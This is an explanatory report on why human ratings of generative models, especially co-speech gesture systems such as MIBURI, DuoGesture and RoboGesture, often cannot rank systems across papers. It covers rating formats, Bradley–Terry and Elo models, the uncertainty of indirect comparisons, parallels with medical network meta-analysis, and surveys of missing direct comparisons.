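# Why human ratings of generative models often cannot rank systems

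## How people rate generated output and what papers report

Generative models produce text, images, speech, music, video and the movements of animated characters. Researchers who build such a model usually run a human evaluation, in which they show people its output, often next to the output of older models, and ask which is better or how good each one is. The paper then reports the answers as a few numbers or a bar chart. Even when every study is sound, readers often cannot work out from these studies which models are best.

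In this report, a system is a generative model in the exact version and settings that produced the rated output. A rater is a person who judges items in a study, and a stimulus is one item that the rater reads, hears or watches. A baseline is an existing system that researchers include in their study to compare with their own.

### Three gesture systems from 2026

Co-speech gesture generation produces body movements to go with a recording of speech, for an animated figure or a robot. Three research groups have published new systems for it. *MIBURI* (Mughal, Dabral and colleagues, 2026) generates gestures while the speech is still coming in. *DuoGesture* (Paar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates rhythmic movements and meaning-bearing movements separately and then blends them. *RoboGesture* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) moves the arms and hands of a humanoid robot. In each group's study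 with raters, its own system came out ahead of every baseline.

| System | Raters | What each rater did | Opponents | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIBURI | 53 | 15 forced choices between two clips | EMAGE, GestureLSM, real motion | share of choices won, as a chart |
| DuoGesture | 30 | scored 24 clips on a five-point scale | EMAGE, SemTalk, real motion | average scores, as a chart |
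| RoboGesture | 100 | 40 forced choices between two clips | LivelySpeaker, DiffSHEG, SemTalk, Semantic Gesticulator | merit score between −1 and 1 |

The papers don't show which of the three new systems is best. No rater in these studies saw output from more than one of them, so any ranking has to rely on comparisons with the baselines.

MIBURI and DuoGesture cannot be ranked against each other through their separate comparisons with EMAGE, a system from 2024. Raters chose MIBURI over EMAGE more often than not, and they gave DuoGesture a higher average score than EMAGE. A share of choices has no fixed conversion to a gap between averages, because how often people pick one clip over another also depends on how widely their opinions vary. The questions differed too. Mughal and colleagues asked which sequence "looks more natural" and which fits the spoken content better. Paar and colleagues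 asked for scores on naturalness, on diversity of motion, and, as a single item, on alignment with the content and timing of the speech.

DuoGesture and RoboGesture both use SemTalk as a baseline, but this link is even looser. In the DuoGesture study, SemTalk's motion animated a virtual human. For the RoboGesture study, Wang and colleagues had to transfer that motion to the robot's joints, and on one of their two test sets the transferred motion made the robot collide with its own body in 52.8% of frames. One of the four questions they asked raters was about physical plausibility. To check whether the transfer had put the baselines at a disadvantage, they retrained two of them, but not SemTalk, directly on robot motion, and the automatic scores barely changed. They also published each system's results pooled over all its opponents, so readers cannot tell how often raters chose RoboGesture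 over SemTalk. MIBURI and RoboGesture share no baseline.

Newer studies have so far added to the list of candidates. In *GestureFAR* (2026), 20 raters scored clips from MIBURI, GestureLSM and the paper's new system, which came first. The study did not include DuoGesture or RoboGesture.

### From systems to a summary number

Researchers first decide which systems to include. They include their own, often add real human output as an upper reference point, and tend to choose baselines they can get to run. Wang and colleagues used baselines whose makers had released trained versions. Mughal and colleagues retrained EMAGE for their tests on many speakers because no such version was available. The name EMAGE can therefore refer to different systems in different papers.

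Researchers then choose the inputs, which are prompts for a text or image model and speech recordings for a gesture model. Some choose at random. *GestAdapt* (2026), a paper on gestures for robots with limited room to move, showed raters 12 random 8-second clips. Others choose inputs that suit what they want to test. To test whether gestures carry meaning, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, picked the 10-second windows in which the original speaker had made the most gestures that carried meaning. Those windows gave a system that excels at small rhythmic movements less chance to show it.

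Every system then produces output for the same inputs, and the researchers turn that output into stimuli. Text needs almost no preparation, but motion has to be rendered as video, which requires choosing a figure, camera and crop. Milkin and colleagues kept these the same across systems.

The raters may be paid strangers from an online platform or people at the researchers' own institution; in *Semantic Motion Anchors* (2026) they were mainly university staff and students. Careful studies check whether raters pay attention. Paar and colleagues asked what topic the speaker had been talking about and dropped raters who got it wrong. Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) used a more elaborate method in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*. They mixed in test items with known answers, some showing a correct reference text and others a reference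 for a different input. In an evaluation of German-to-English translation, this exposed 5 unreliable raters out of 88. Even a few such raters can matter, because in the team's earlier trials a handful had sometimes done as much as half of all the work.

Researchers must also choose a response scale, how many labels to collect for each answer, and how to combine them. Khashabi and colleagues tested some of these choices on 360 answers that a single model gave in a question-answering task, repeating the rating on three different days. It made little difference whether raters used a five-step agreement scale or a plain yes or no, or whether the researchers averaged the labels or took a majority vote. The number of answers rated mattered more. For the same total number of labels, labeling each answer once gave steadier results than labeling a third as many answers three times each. One model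 on one task is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result makes sense because a second label on the same answer adds less information than a first label on another.

### The main response formats

**Single ratings.** The rater sees one stimulus and places it on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. In the telephone industry's classic version the steps read bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. The average over all raters and stimuli is the system's mean opinion score, or MOS:

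MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

where each r is one rating and n is the number of ratings. In *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* (2026), for example, 15 raters gave the new system a MOS of 4.3 for how well its gestures kept time with the speech. The attraction of such a number is that it belongs to one system alone. Khashabi and colleagues made this a design principle, because a new system with an absolute score can go straight into a list with all earlier ones. The principle holds only if a 4.3 means the same thing from one study to the next.

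In a **pairwise comparison**, the rater sees two stimuli made from the same input and says which is better. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins against a given opponent, where 50% is chance level. A win rate does not measure whether either system is good, which is one reason to include real human output among the opponents.

The MIBURI and RoboGesture studies used a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one output. Other studies allow ties. In *SiGnature* (2026), for example, each of 32 raters made eight comparisons with "Tie" as a third option. Studies that allow ties need a rule for counting them. Suppose a system wins 10 comparisons, loses 4 and ties 6. Its win rate is 65% if each tie counts as half a win, 71% if ties are dropped, and 50% if wins are divided by all comparisons. All three methods are defensible, so readers cannot interpret the percentage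 unless they know which one was used.

With more than two systems, researchers need to merge many win rates into one figure per system. The Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single strength, is the usual tool. Wang and colleagues used something simpler. If a system appears in N comparisons and wins V of them, its merit score is

m = 2V/N − 1

which is only the pooled win rate stretched to run from −1 to 1. RoboGesture's 0.305 for overall preference on the first test set means that it won about 65% of its comparisons, and SemTalk's −0.013 means about 49%. Both figures depend on the company. Replace the weakest of the five systems with a strong one, and every other merit score is likely to fall although nobody's gestures have changed.

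In **ranking**, the rater puts several stimuli in order, and the summary is an average rank or an average number of points per rank. Wang and colleagues did this indirectly when they compared variants of their own system. Raters scored all variants of a clip from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only the order, giving 9 points for first place, 8 for second and so on. This evens out the difference between lenient and strict raters, but it also discards how far apart the scores were. A variant gets the same one-point lead over the next whether its score was slightly higher or much higher.

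**MUSHRA** (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) is a method from audio engineering that the International Telecommunication Union standardized. The rater hears a labelled reference recording and then scores several versions of it from 0 to 100, switching between them at will. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the reference and at least one deliberately degraded copy, the anchor. A rater who does not score the hidden reference near the top has probably not heard the differences, and researchers can exclude that rater. Each system's scores are averaged, as in a MOS, but each score comes from a side-by-side comparison, and the reference and anchor fix the two ends of the scale. Researchers have to decide what to use as the reference when no single correct output exists, as with an open-ended story or a gesture.

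### Why researchers ask people at all

Automatic metrics cost less than raters and give the same answer every time. Most text metrics measure how closely an output resembles one or a few human-written references. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation in text generation, that this fails when a task has many good answers, because a few references cannot cover them, and that the problem grows as tasks become more open-ended. A false summary that copies the right phrases scores higher than a good summary in unexpected words. In one experiment they review, Kryscinski and colleagues had people grade summaries for relevance, faithfulness and two aspects of language quality. ROUGE, the standard overlap metric for summaries, had no significant correlation with any of the four.

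Gestures raise the same difficulty, since a speaker can accompany one sentence with many different movements or keep still. Researchers in that field therefore often compare whole collections of motion. Their most common metric, the Fréchet gesture distance, measures how far the statistics of generated motion are from those of real motion, and lower is better. It does not settle the puzzle of the three systems either. For EMAGE on the multi-speaker version of BEAT2, a standard set of gesture recordings, Mughal and colleagues report a distance of 0.850, Paar and colleagues report 0.564, and *GestureFAR* reports 0.692. The metric always gives the same score for the same motion, but a system's score changes when the training or the selection of speakers differs. Rankings can also reverse within one paper. MIBURI does worse than EMAGE on a single speaker (0.753 against 0.552) but better on 23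 speakers (0.480 against 0.850).

Milkin and colleagues compared 13 metrics with the opinions of 101 raters on four systems, and no metric accounted for all five qualities the raters were asked about. SemTalk and GestureLSM were level by Fréchet distance and EMAGE was the worst of the four, but the raters generally put GestureLSM last.

The metrics do have some use. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that they can help to rank translation systems, and Paar and colleagues defend the Fréchet distance as the only metric that tracked human judgment in an earlier gesture challenge. A newer option is to have AI models that can process video judge the output. In *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026), the average ratings from such models correlated above 0.9 with those from people across systems. The paper still treats human ratings as the gold standard for validating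 the AI judges, and recommends the AI judges only for preliminary comparisons.

### Three claims a study can support

The most modest claim is that a change helped. Researchers test this by comparing two versions of their own system that differ in one component. In *GestAdapt*, the new component adapts gestures to the space a robot has available, and 30 raters gave an average of 3.24 out of 5 with it, 2.43 without it and 3.68 for real motion. The component closed about two thirds of the gap to real motion. Stricter raters might have given lower scores overall, but the conclusion would probably have held, because the same people judged both versions under the same conditions. One study in *Semantic Motion Anchors* likewise varies a single component by comparing two methods of looking up a fitting gesture for a word. An identical generator turns either result into motion, so any preference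 among the raters can only come from the lookup.

A bolder claim is that a system beats a named rival. For example, raters preferred MIBURI to GestureLSM on naturalness (p < 0.001) and, with weaker statistical support, on fit with the speech (p < 0.05). Such a claim needs a fair version of the rival and a direct comparison, in which the same raters judge both systems under the same conditions. The result then holds for the version, clips and question tested. In the *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* study, the 15 raters clearly preferred GestureLSM to EMAGE, two older systems. Milkin and colleagues, who had retrained both on a larger set of speakers, found the opposite order. Both results may be correct, but "GestureLSM beats EMAGE" omits the versions, clips and question behind the first one.

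The third claim is that a system is the best available, or "state of the art". It covers every rival, including those that no rater in the study saw. A gesture study has room for perhaps two to five systems, so researchers have to assume something about the others. They usually assume that a system that beats last year's strongest baseline also beats everything that baseline had beaten, and everything else released in the meantime. That assumption requires results from separate papers to be comparable. Khashabi and colleagues warned in 2021 that when researchers each design their own study of generated text, nobody can compare the results, and Milkin and colleagues wrote much the same about gestures in 2026. MIBURI, DuoGesture and RoboGesture have no fault on the first two claims but leave this one open.

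## The evidence needed to rank two systems

Separate studies of MIBURI and DuoGesture both include EMAGE, which makes it a shared baseline. Ranking MIBURI against DuoGesture from their results against EMAGE is an indirect comparison. Such a comparison can be sound, but it requires more than a baseline with the same name in both papers.

### The comparison graph

A comparison graph shows which comparisons exist. Each system is a point, and each direct comparison is a line between two points. Without its side branches, the graph for the three gesture systems is a chain:

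MIBURI — EMAGE — DuoGesture — SemTalk — RoboGesture

A chain of comparisons therefore connects MIBURI to RoboGesture. To rank the two systems from it, a reader needs the same kind of number for every comparison, which the three studies do not provide.

There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n systems, but directly comparing n − 1 well-chosen pairs is enough to link all the systems, at least indirectly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, of which only nine need direct comparison. Indirect comparison is therefore attractive in a field like gesture generation, where Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, found direct comparisons for fewer than 6% of the pairs among 26 recent models.

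### One strength per system

In the Bradley–Terry model, each system's strength is a positive number s, and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time. A's odds against B (its wins per loss) are 3 to 1, the ratio of their strengths. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

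Chess players know a close relative, the Elo rating. If each strength is written as a power of ten, s = 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is the rating. Equal ratings mean 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that rates AI models from people's votes, uses this scale and fits the model in the same way as the public leaderboard Arena.ai. It centers the ratings on 1000, but that is only a convention. Adding 500 points to every system would leave all the predicted win rates as they were.

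Indirect comparison works under this model because odds multiply. If A's odds against X are 2 to 1 and X's odds against B are 3 to 1, then A's odds against B must be 6 to 1, a win rate of 86%. Good showed in 1955 that this rule, the transitivity of odds, leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The rule also means far fewer measurements are needed, since nine gaps between strengths fix all 45 win rates among ten systems. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can express far fewer patterns of preference than raters can produce.

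Researchers usually estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, using a program to search for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The calculation uses every route through the graph at once, but it does not always have a solution.

### When the votes can produce a ranking

Suppose raters have compared A with B, and C with D, but nobody has compared either of the first two systems with either of the last two. A won 76% of its votes against B, and C won 76% against D. Here are three sets of Elo ratings for the four systems:

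| A | B | C | D | A over B | C over D | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1000 | 1200 | 1000 | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| 1200 | 1000 | 1500 | 1300 | 76% | 76% | 15% |
| 1200 | 1000 | 900 | 700 | 76% | 76% | 85% |

All three fit the votes perfectly but differ completely on A and C. A million more votes on the same two pairs would not help, because those votes only measure the gap within each pair. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states the general rule that no amount of data can rank items from different groups against each other if no comparison links the groups. A study comparing B with C would solve the problem by measuring the distance between the two pairs.

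Even a connected graph may not be enough. If A wins every vote, the program can always improve the fit by raising A's rating, so the best value is infinite. If A and B have each beaten X by 20 votes to 0, the graph connects A to B through X, but the votes contain no information about which of the two is better. Zermelo and later Ford proved that a unique set of finite strengths exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the systems into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo give an equivalent condition that is easier to check by hand, which is that there must be a chain from every system to every other in which each system has beaten the next at least once.

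Statisticians can still estimate ratings when the condition fails. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win–loss record so that finite strengths always exist. This is fairly harmless when a system is undefeated after a few votes and needs a provisional rating. But when two groups of systems are unconnected, the gap between their ratings comes from the alteration rather than from any rater, and the final ratings look the same as ordinary ones.

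### A worked indirect comparison

Suppose two research groups each test a new system against the same baseline, X. System A beats X in 70 of 100 votes, and system B beats X in 80 of 100. Is A or B better, and how sure can a reader be?

The two percentages do not give B's win rate against A directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model the right quantity to subtract is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because odds multiply and their logarithms therefore add:

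A over X: ln(70/30) = 0.847

B over X: ln(80/20) = 1.386

B over A: 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539

Turning this back into odds gives e^0.539 = 1.714, so B should beat A in 1.714/2.714 = 63% of votes. On the Elo scale the lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.714), or about 94 points.

Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument by Jech that reaches the same figure without logarithms. Suppose we draw one vote at random from each study. B gets a point if B beat X and A lost to X, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A gets a point if A won and B lost, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If both won or both lost, neither gets a point. B therefore gets 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of the points. The argument also shows how little each vote contributes, because 62% of the draws give neither system a point.

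The uncertainty is correspondingly large. The variance of a log-odds estimate is roughly 1/wins + 1/losses, and subtracting two independent estimates adds their variances. The last row below shows what would happen if the 200 votes had compared A and B directly, with the same result of 63% for B.

| Comparison | Votes | Log-odds | Variance | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over X | 100 | 0.847 | 0.0476 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
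| B over X | 100 | 1.386 | 0.0625 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| B over A, indirect | 200 in all | 0.539 | 0.1101 | 63% | 47% to 77% |
| B over A, direct | 200 | 0.539 | 0.0215 | 63% | 56% to 70% |

For the indirect comparison, the standard error is √0.1101 = 0.332, so the interval in log-odds is 0.539 ± 1.96 × 0.332, or −0.111 to 1.189. In Elo points, B could be anywhere from 19 behind A to 207 ahead. Both groups have convincing evidence that their system beats the baseline, but a reader who combines their results cannot rule out that A is the better system, whereas the direct study would have settled which is better.

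The indirect comparison has about five times the variance of the direct one. Most of this increase is typical of indirect comparisons. Mills, Ghement and colleagues (2011) note in *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* that an indirect estimate needs on average four times as many trials as a direct one for equal precision, if the trials are equally informative. Splitting the votes between two studies doubles the variance of each result, and adding the two results doubles it again. The rest of the increase occurs because both systems beat X easily, and lopsided votes give a less precise estimate of log-odds than close ones. With the same percentages, showing that B is ahead of A at the usual 5% level would take about 57 direct votes or 292 indirect ones.

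### What the inference takes for granted

The interval from 47% to 77% covers only the luck of the draw in the votes, and it treats every vote as independent. The calculation also relies on several assumptions that the votes themselves cannot confirm:

- X was the same system in both studies. Any difference between the two copies goes straight into the result. If B's group ran a copy of X that was 94 Elo points weaker than the one A's group used, B's whole lead would be an artifact, and collecting more votes would only make the wrong answer look more certain. EMAGE, with its retrained versions, carries this risk.
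- The prompts or other inputs were similar in the ways that matter. Harder inputs do no damage if they hurt both systems in a study equally. They do if they change the gap. Clips full of meaningful gestures, such as Milkin and colleagues selected, would widen B's lead over X if B specialized in meaning, and A's group might have used random clips.
- The raters were similar, including in how carefully they worked. If a fifth of the votes in B's study had come from people clicking at random, a true win rate of 80% would have shown up as 74%, and the indirect estimate for B over A would have dropped from 63% to 55%.
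- The raters answered the same question. A lead over X in naturalness and a lead over X in fit with the speech cannot be subtracted from each other in any useful way.
- One strength per system is enough to describe the raters' preferences.

Researchers can help with the first four by sharing their files, inputs and instructions. The last is a claim about people's preferences, and it can be false even in a perfectly run study.

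### When preferences go in a circle

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the simplest example. Three raters each rank systems A, B and C:

- Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Rater 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Rater 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Even if three raters each rank systems A, B and C consistently, their pairwise votes can show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by two votes to one, so that no system is best by majority vote. The raters might care about different things, one about naturalness, another about rhythm and the third about meaning.

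The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a cycle. Each system has won half of its votes, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, although one system in each pair wins 67% of the time. Comparing A with C indirectly, through B, is even less accurate. A's odds against B are 2 to 1, and so are B's against C, which implies that A beats C 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), but A wins only 33% of the direct votes between them.

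Disagreement among raters is only one source of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) lists two others from voting theory, which are comparisons that involve several qualities at once and correlated random errors. To handle disagreement, the paper fits several Bradley–Terry models at once and lets each choice follow one of them. This describes the choices better but doesn't produce the single ranking that most readers wanted.

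The best evidence of how much this matters with real votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples of models in which the first had won most of its votes against the second, and the second against the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of the triples. The other 23% are not all cycles, because a majority based on few votes can be luck, so the figure is at most weak evidence of a problem.

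*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. This is probably because near-copies are alike in most ways, so people judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Assuming that each model has a single strength therefore seems good enough for roughly ordering language models with many Arena votes. It is less reliable for estimating the exact odds between two closely related systems, which developers with a new version often want to know. Neither result is strong evidence about gesture or music studies with a few dozen raters.

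### Indirect comparison in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when two drugs have each been tested against a placebo but never against each other. *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (Bucher et al., 1997) proposed what is now the standard solution for the simple case. Researchers subtract one drug's advantage over the placebo from the other's, as in the example with A, B and X.

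They proposed it as an alternative to a cruder method, which pools everyone who took the first drug and compares them with everyone who took the second. Pooling loses the benefit of randomization, because the two groups of patients come from different trials and may differ in many ways. The current handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, rules out the cruder method in its chapter *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024). *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* (de la Cuadra-Grande, Arruñada and colleagues, 2026) also calls such comparisons "naïve" and advises against them for drug assessment in the European Union. Comparing mean opinion scores from different papers is the same naive method.

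Bucher and colleagues tried their approach on two treatments that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. Trials had also compared the two treatments directly. The indirect comparison strongly favored one treatment, with an odds ratio of 0.37 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.65). The direct trials favored the same treatment by much less, with a risk ratio of 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90). Part of the gap arises because an odds ratio lies further from 1 than a risk ratio for the same data. The difference could also have been chance (p = 0.11). Still, a reader with only the indirect result would have expected a considerably larger benefit, and Bucher and colleagues advise researchers to seek direct comparisons.

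Network meta-analysis extends the method to any number of treatments and combines direct with indirect evidence. According to Chaimani and colleagues, the treatments must form a connected network, and the sets of trials must be similar, on average, in everything that could change the relative effects, a requirement they call transitivity. The common treatment must also be similar in both sets. If patients saw a dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other, "dietitian" is not a safe link between them. One useful check is whether a single trial could sensibly have included all the treatments. For generative models, the equivalent is whether all the systems could have worked from the same inputs and produced output for the same kind of display.

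Medicine has an advantage over pairwise voting because each treatment has its own average outcome in a given group of patients. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the true differences between treatments must therefore add up on a suitable scale, so the difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Pairwise votes compare two outputs with each other, and the results need not add up in this way. Drug trials can still mislead because they differ from one another, but true average outcomes in a single group of patients cannot form a cycle like the one among the three raters.

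The remaining condition, coherence, requires direct and indirect evidence to agree. Researchers can test it only where the network contains a closed loop. If A and B have each been compared only with X, researchers cannot check the indirect result without further information, as *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* points out for the equivalent pair of drug trials.

Even with a loop, the consistency check is weak. Suppose a third group compares A with B directly and finds that A wins 55 of 100 votes, whereas the earlier studies implied that B would win 63%. The log-odds for B over A are −0.201 from the direct study and 0.539 from the indirect route, a difference of 0.740 with a standard error of 0.388. That gives p ≈ 0.06, so a test at the usual 5% level would not flag a conflict. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, would then put B's win rate at almost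 exactly 50%, although neither estimate pointed to a tie.

Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, ran tests of this kind on 201 published medical networks. They found evidence of inconsistency in 14%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. They estimate that 12% to 20% of the networks are truly inconsistent, because the tests miss many real inconsistencies. Inspecting the trials beforehand is not a dependable substitute for these tests. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, concluded that ratings of the trials' similarity did not predict well enough where direct and indirect results would disagree.

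Differences between studies also make the usual intervals too narrow. In simulations by Mills and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% to 88% of the time when effects varied strongly between trials and one of the two comparisons rested on a single trial. In the A, B and X example, each comparison rests on a single study. Adding the same amount of variation to each (a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds) widens the indirect interval for B over A from 47–77% to 32–86%. The interval from a single direct study would also widen, because another group might have found a somewhat different gap, but only to 43–80%.

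## Why most systems are never compared directly

Gesture researchers have counted the comparisons missing from their field. For *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), Nagy, Voss and colleagues searched the titles of papers from leading graphics and computer vision conferences since 2022 and found 24 that presented a system for 3D gestures. For each pair of systems, they checked both papers for human ratings that could help rank the two. Nagy and colleagues repeated this for their 2025 survey, with 26 systems from five such conferences between 2023 and 2025.

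| | 2024 count | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 24 | 26 |
| Possible pairs | 276 | 325 |
| Compared directly | 19 | 19 |
| Only a shared baseline | 55 | 57 |
| Neither | 202 | 249 |

Direct comparisons covered just under 7% of system pairs in 2024 and just under 6% in 2025. The two periods overlap, so these figures are not independent evidence. In the 2025 data, 76.6% of pairs had neither a direct nor an indirect link. Connecting 26 systems takes at least 25 comparisons, so the 19 in that data leave the systems in at least seven groups with no comparisons between them.

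Both counts miss some evidence. They cover only systems published at a handful of conferences. In the 2024 count, a comparison was direct only if one system's own paper tested the other system, so a third group's study that used both as baselines did not count. The counts also did not follow longer chains of comparisons, so a pair like MIBURI and RoboGesture would appear under "neither".

The figures for shared baselines are also less comparable than they look. The 2024 count was supposed to include only shared baselines that were among the 24 systems surveyed. But many of the baselines it reports date from 2021 or earlier, before the survey begins, so it seems to include some from outside that group. The 2025 survey counts the two cases separately, with about 35 pairs sharing a baseline from within the survey and about 22 sharing only outside baselines.

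### Different training data

In 2024, Nagy and colleagues named the variety of datasets as the main reason for the missing comparisons. The most popular dataset, BEAT, appeared in 8 of the 24 papers, TED in 6 and Trinity in 5. Another 16 datasets each appeared in three or fewer.

A gesture system learns to move the skeleton in its training data like the people recorded there. File formats also differ, since some datasets store joint rotations for one particular skeleton, while BEAT2 stores the settings of a standard body model. Researchers who work with BEAT2 therefore have to retrain a system trained on TED, or convert its motion, before they can include it in their study, and either step can make its motion worse.

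Based on the training data listed in the 2025 survey, only 65 of the 325 pairs of systems have a dataset in common. The number rises to 111, about a third, if BEAT2, a refined version of BEAT, counts as the same dataset. But there were only 19 direct comparisons in all, so at least 46 of the 65 pairs were not compared directly despite sharing a dataset. Differences in training data therefore cannot be the only reason for the lack of direct comparisons.

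### Missing code, weights and outputs

Researchers can only test systems they can run. MusicLM and MusicGen, both from 2023, generate music from a text description. MusicLM was never released, whereas MusicGen came with its code and trained weights. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that MusicGen is now the most common open baseline in the papers it reviews. Researchers often cannot rebuild an unreleased system from its description because the training data are missing too. For 43 of the 105 music systems in the tutorial's tables, the data were undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

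Raters, however, need only the outputs, not the code. If every group published the clips from its study, the next group could show them to raters alongside its own. None of the gesture papers in the 2024 count had done so. Two groups have reused the clips from a shared gesture challenge held in 2020, which shows that the idea works. The new system must still generate gestures for the same speech and display them on the same animated figure.

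### The work of adapting a rival

Even with the code, retraining a baseline takes a lot of work. Gesture researchers have no reliable automatic metric, so they adjust settings and choose between versions by watching the motion, and they rarely write down how they did it. According to Nagy and colleagues, this is why baselines retrained by other groups often turn out worse than the originals, for instance with jittery motion.

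Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) met similar problems in *TTSDS2* when they put 20 open text-to-speech systems through a common listening test. They had to use an older version of XTTS because they had trouble getting the newer one to convert spelling into sounds. They also changed ParlerTTS's code so that it could imitate a given voice, and warned that the change might have made it worse.

Comparing systems may also require adapting the inputs. In *ImagenHub*, Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) compared image editors that expect different kinds of text. DiffEdit needs a description of the finished picture and InstructPix2Pix needs an instruction, so the team wrote two prompts with the same meaning for each edit. Writing equivalent prompts may be difficult for music, because the same prompt may not express the same musical content to different systems (*TTM-Bench*, 2026).

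If researchers retrain a rival system and it performs badly, they may be unable to tell whether the system or their retraining is at fault. Publishing the result could be unfair to the system's makers, and fixing the problem could take weeks, so it is easier to leave the system out of the comparison.

### The cost of many pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Six systems form 15 pairs, and 26 systems form 325. Adding a 27th system would add 26 more pairs.

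In the study that Nagy and colleagues ran alongside their 2025 survey, each rater cast 25 votes for £5.25. At that rate, collecting 200 votes for every pair of systems would take 120 raters and £630 for six systems, or 2,600 raters and £13,650 for all 26. These figures cover a single question, such as naturalness, and exclude the recruitment platform's fees.

That is a lot for one paper, but the full quadratic cost applies only to testing a whole field at once. Researchers with a new system need only the comparisons that involve their own. Testing a 27th system against all 26 predecessors would take 208 raters, roughly twice as many as in the RoboGesture study, and cost about £1,100. So raters' pay is probably a smaller obstacle than getting 26 rivals to run on the same speech.

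### Little to gain from a close contest

Authors choose which systems to compare with their own, and when they introduce a system in a paper, they usually need it to win. A strong rival makes a win less likely and harder to prove. If raters choose the new system 70% of the time, about 26 votes are enough to show at the usual 5% significance level that it is ahead. If they choose it 55% of the time, it takes about 386. A small study against a close rival will therefore often be inconclusive, even when the new system is a little better.

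In 2025, Nagy and colleagues suggested that current evaluations may be more useful for getting papers accepted than for measuring quality. Their theory is hard to test, because a paper's list of baselines doesn't show why a rival system is missing. The researchers may have feared losing to it, failed to get it running or not known about it. But whatever their reasons, they have an incentive to avoid comparisons they might lose, which could help explain why so many pairs of systems trained on the same data have not been compared directly.

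### Other kinds of generated output

Many papers on video and image generation include no human ratings. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) found that 44 of 89 papers on video generation relied on automatic metrics alone. If each paper introduced one system, the 89 systems form 3,916 pairs. In 946 of these, about a quarter, neither paper has human ratings, so neither can include a direct human comparison of the two systems. Of the papers that did use human ratings, nearly 70% had people compare videos with each other, but the number of prompts often differed between studies by a factor of several dozen. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that many had no human evaluation or described it poorly.

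Ku and colleagues found much the same causes in image generation as Nagy and colleagues found for gestures. Research groups had each made their own test inputs, some systems had been tuned far more than others, and rating instructions varied from paper to paper. When Ku's team had raters judge about 30 systems under a single protocol, the results agreed with 83% of the published rankings.

That figure suggests that authors mostly report their own comparisons correctly, but it provides little evidence about pairs that nobody had tested. One of the exceptions shows how much a result can depend on the inputs authors choose. The paper on Pix2PixZero, an image editor, had tested only edits that swap one word for another. On a wider range of edits, Pix2PixZero tied for last among eight editors.

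Public code and weights do not guarantee comparable ratings. All 20 speech systems in *TTSDS2* had both. According to the main text, all but two also had published listener ratings, although a table in the appendix marks only 12. The ratings came from different listeners and different recordings, and Minixhofer and colleagues concluded that these ratings could not be used to compare the systems.

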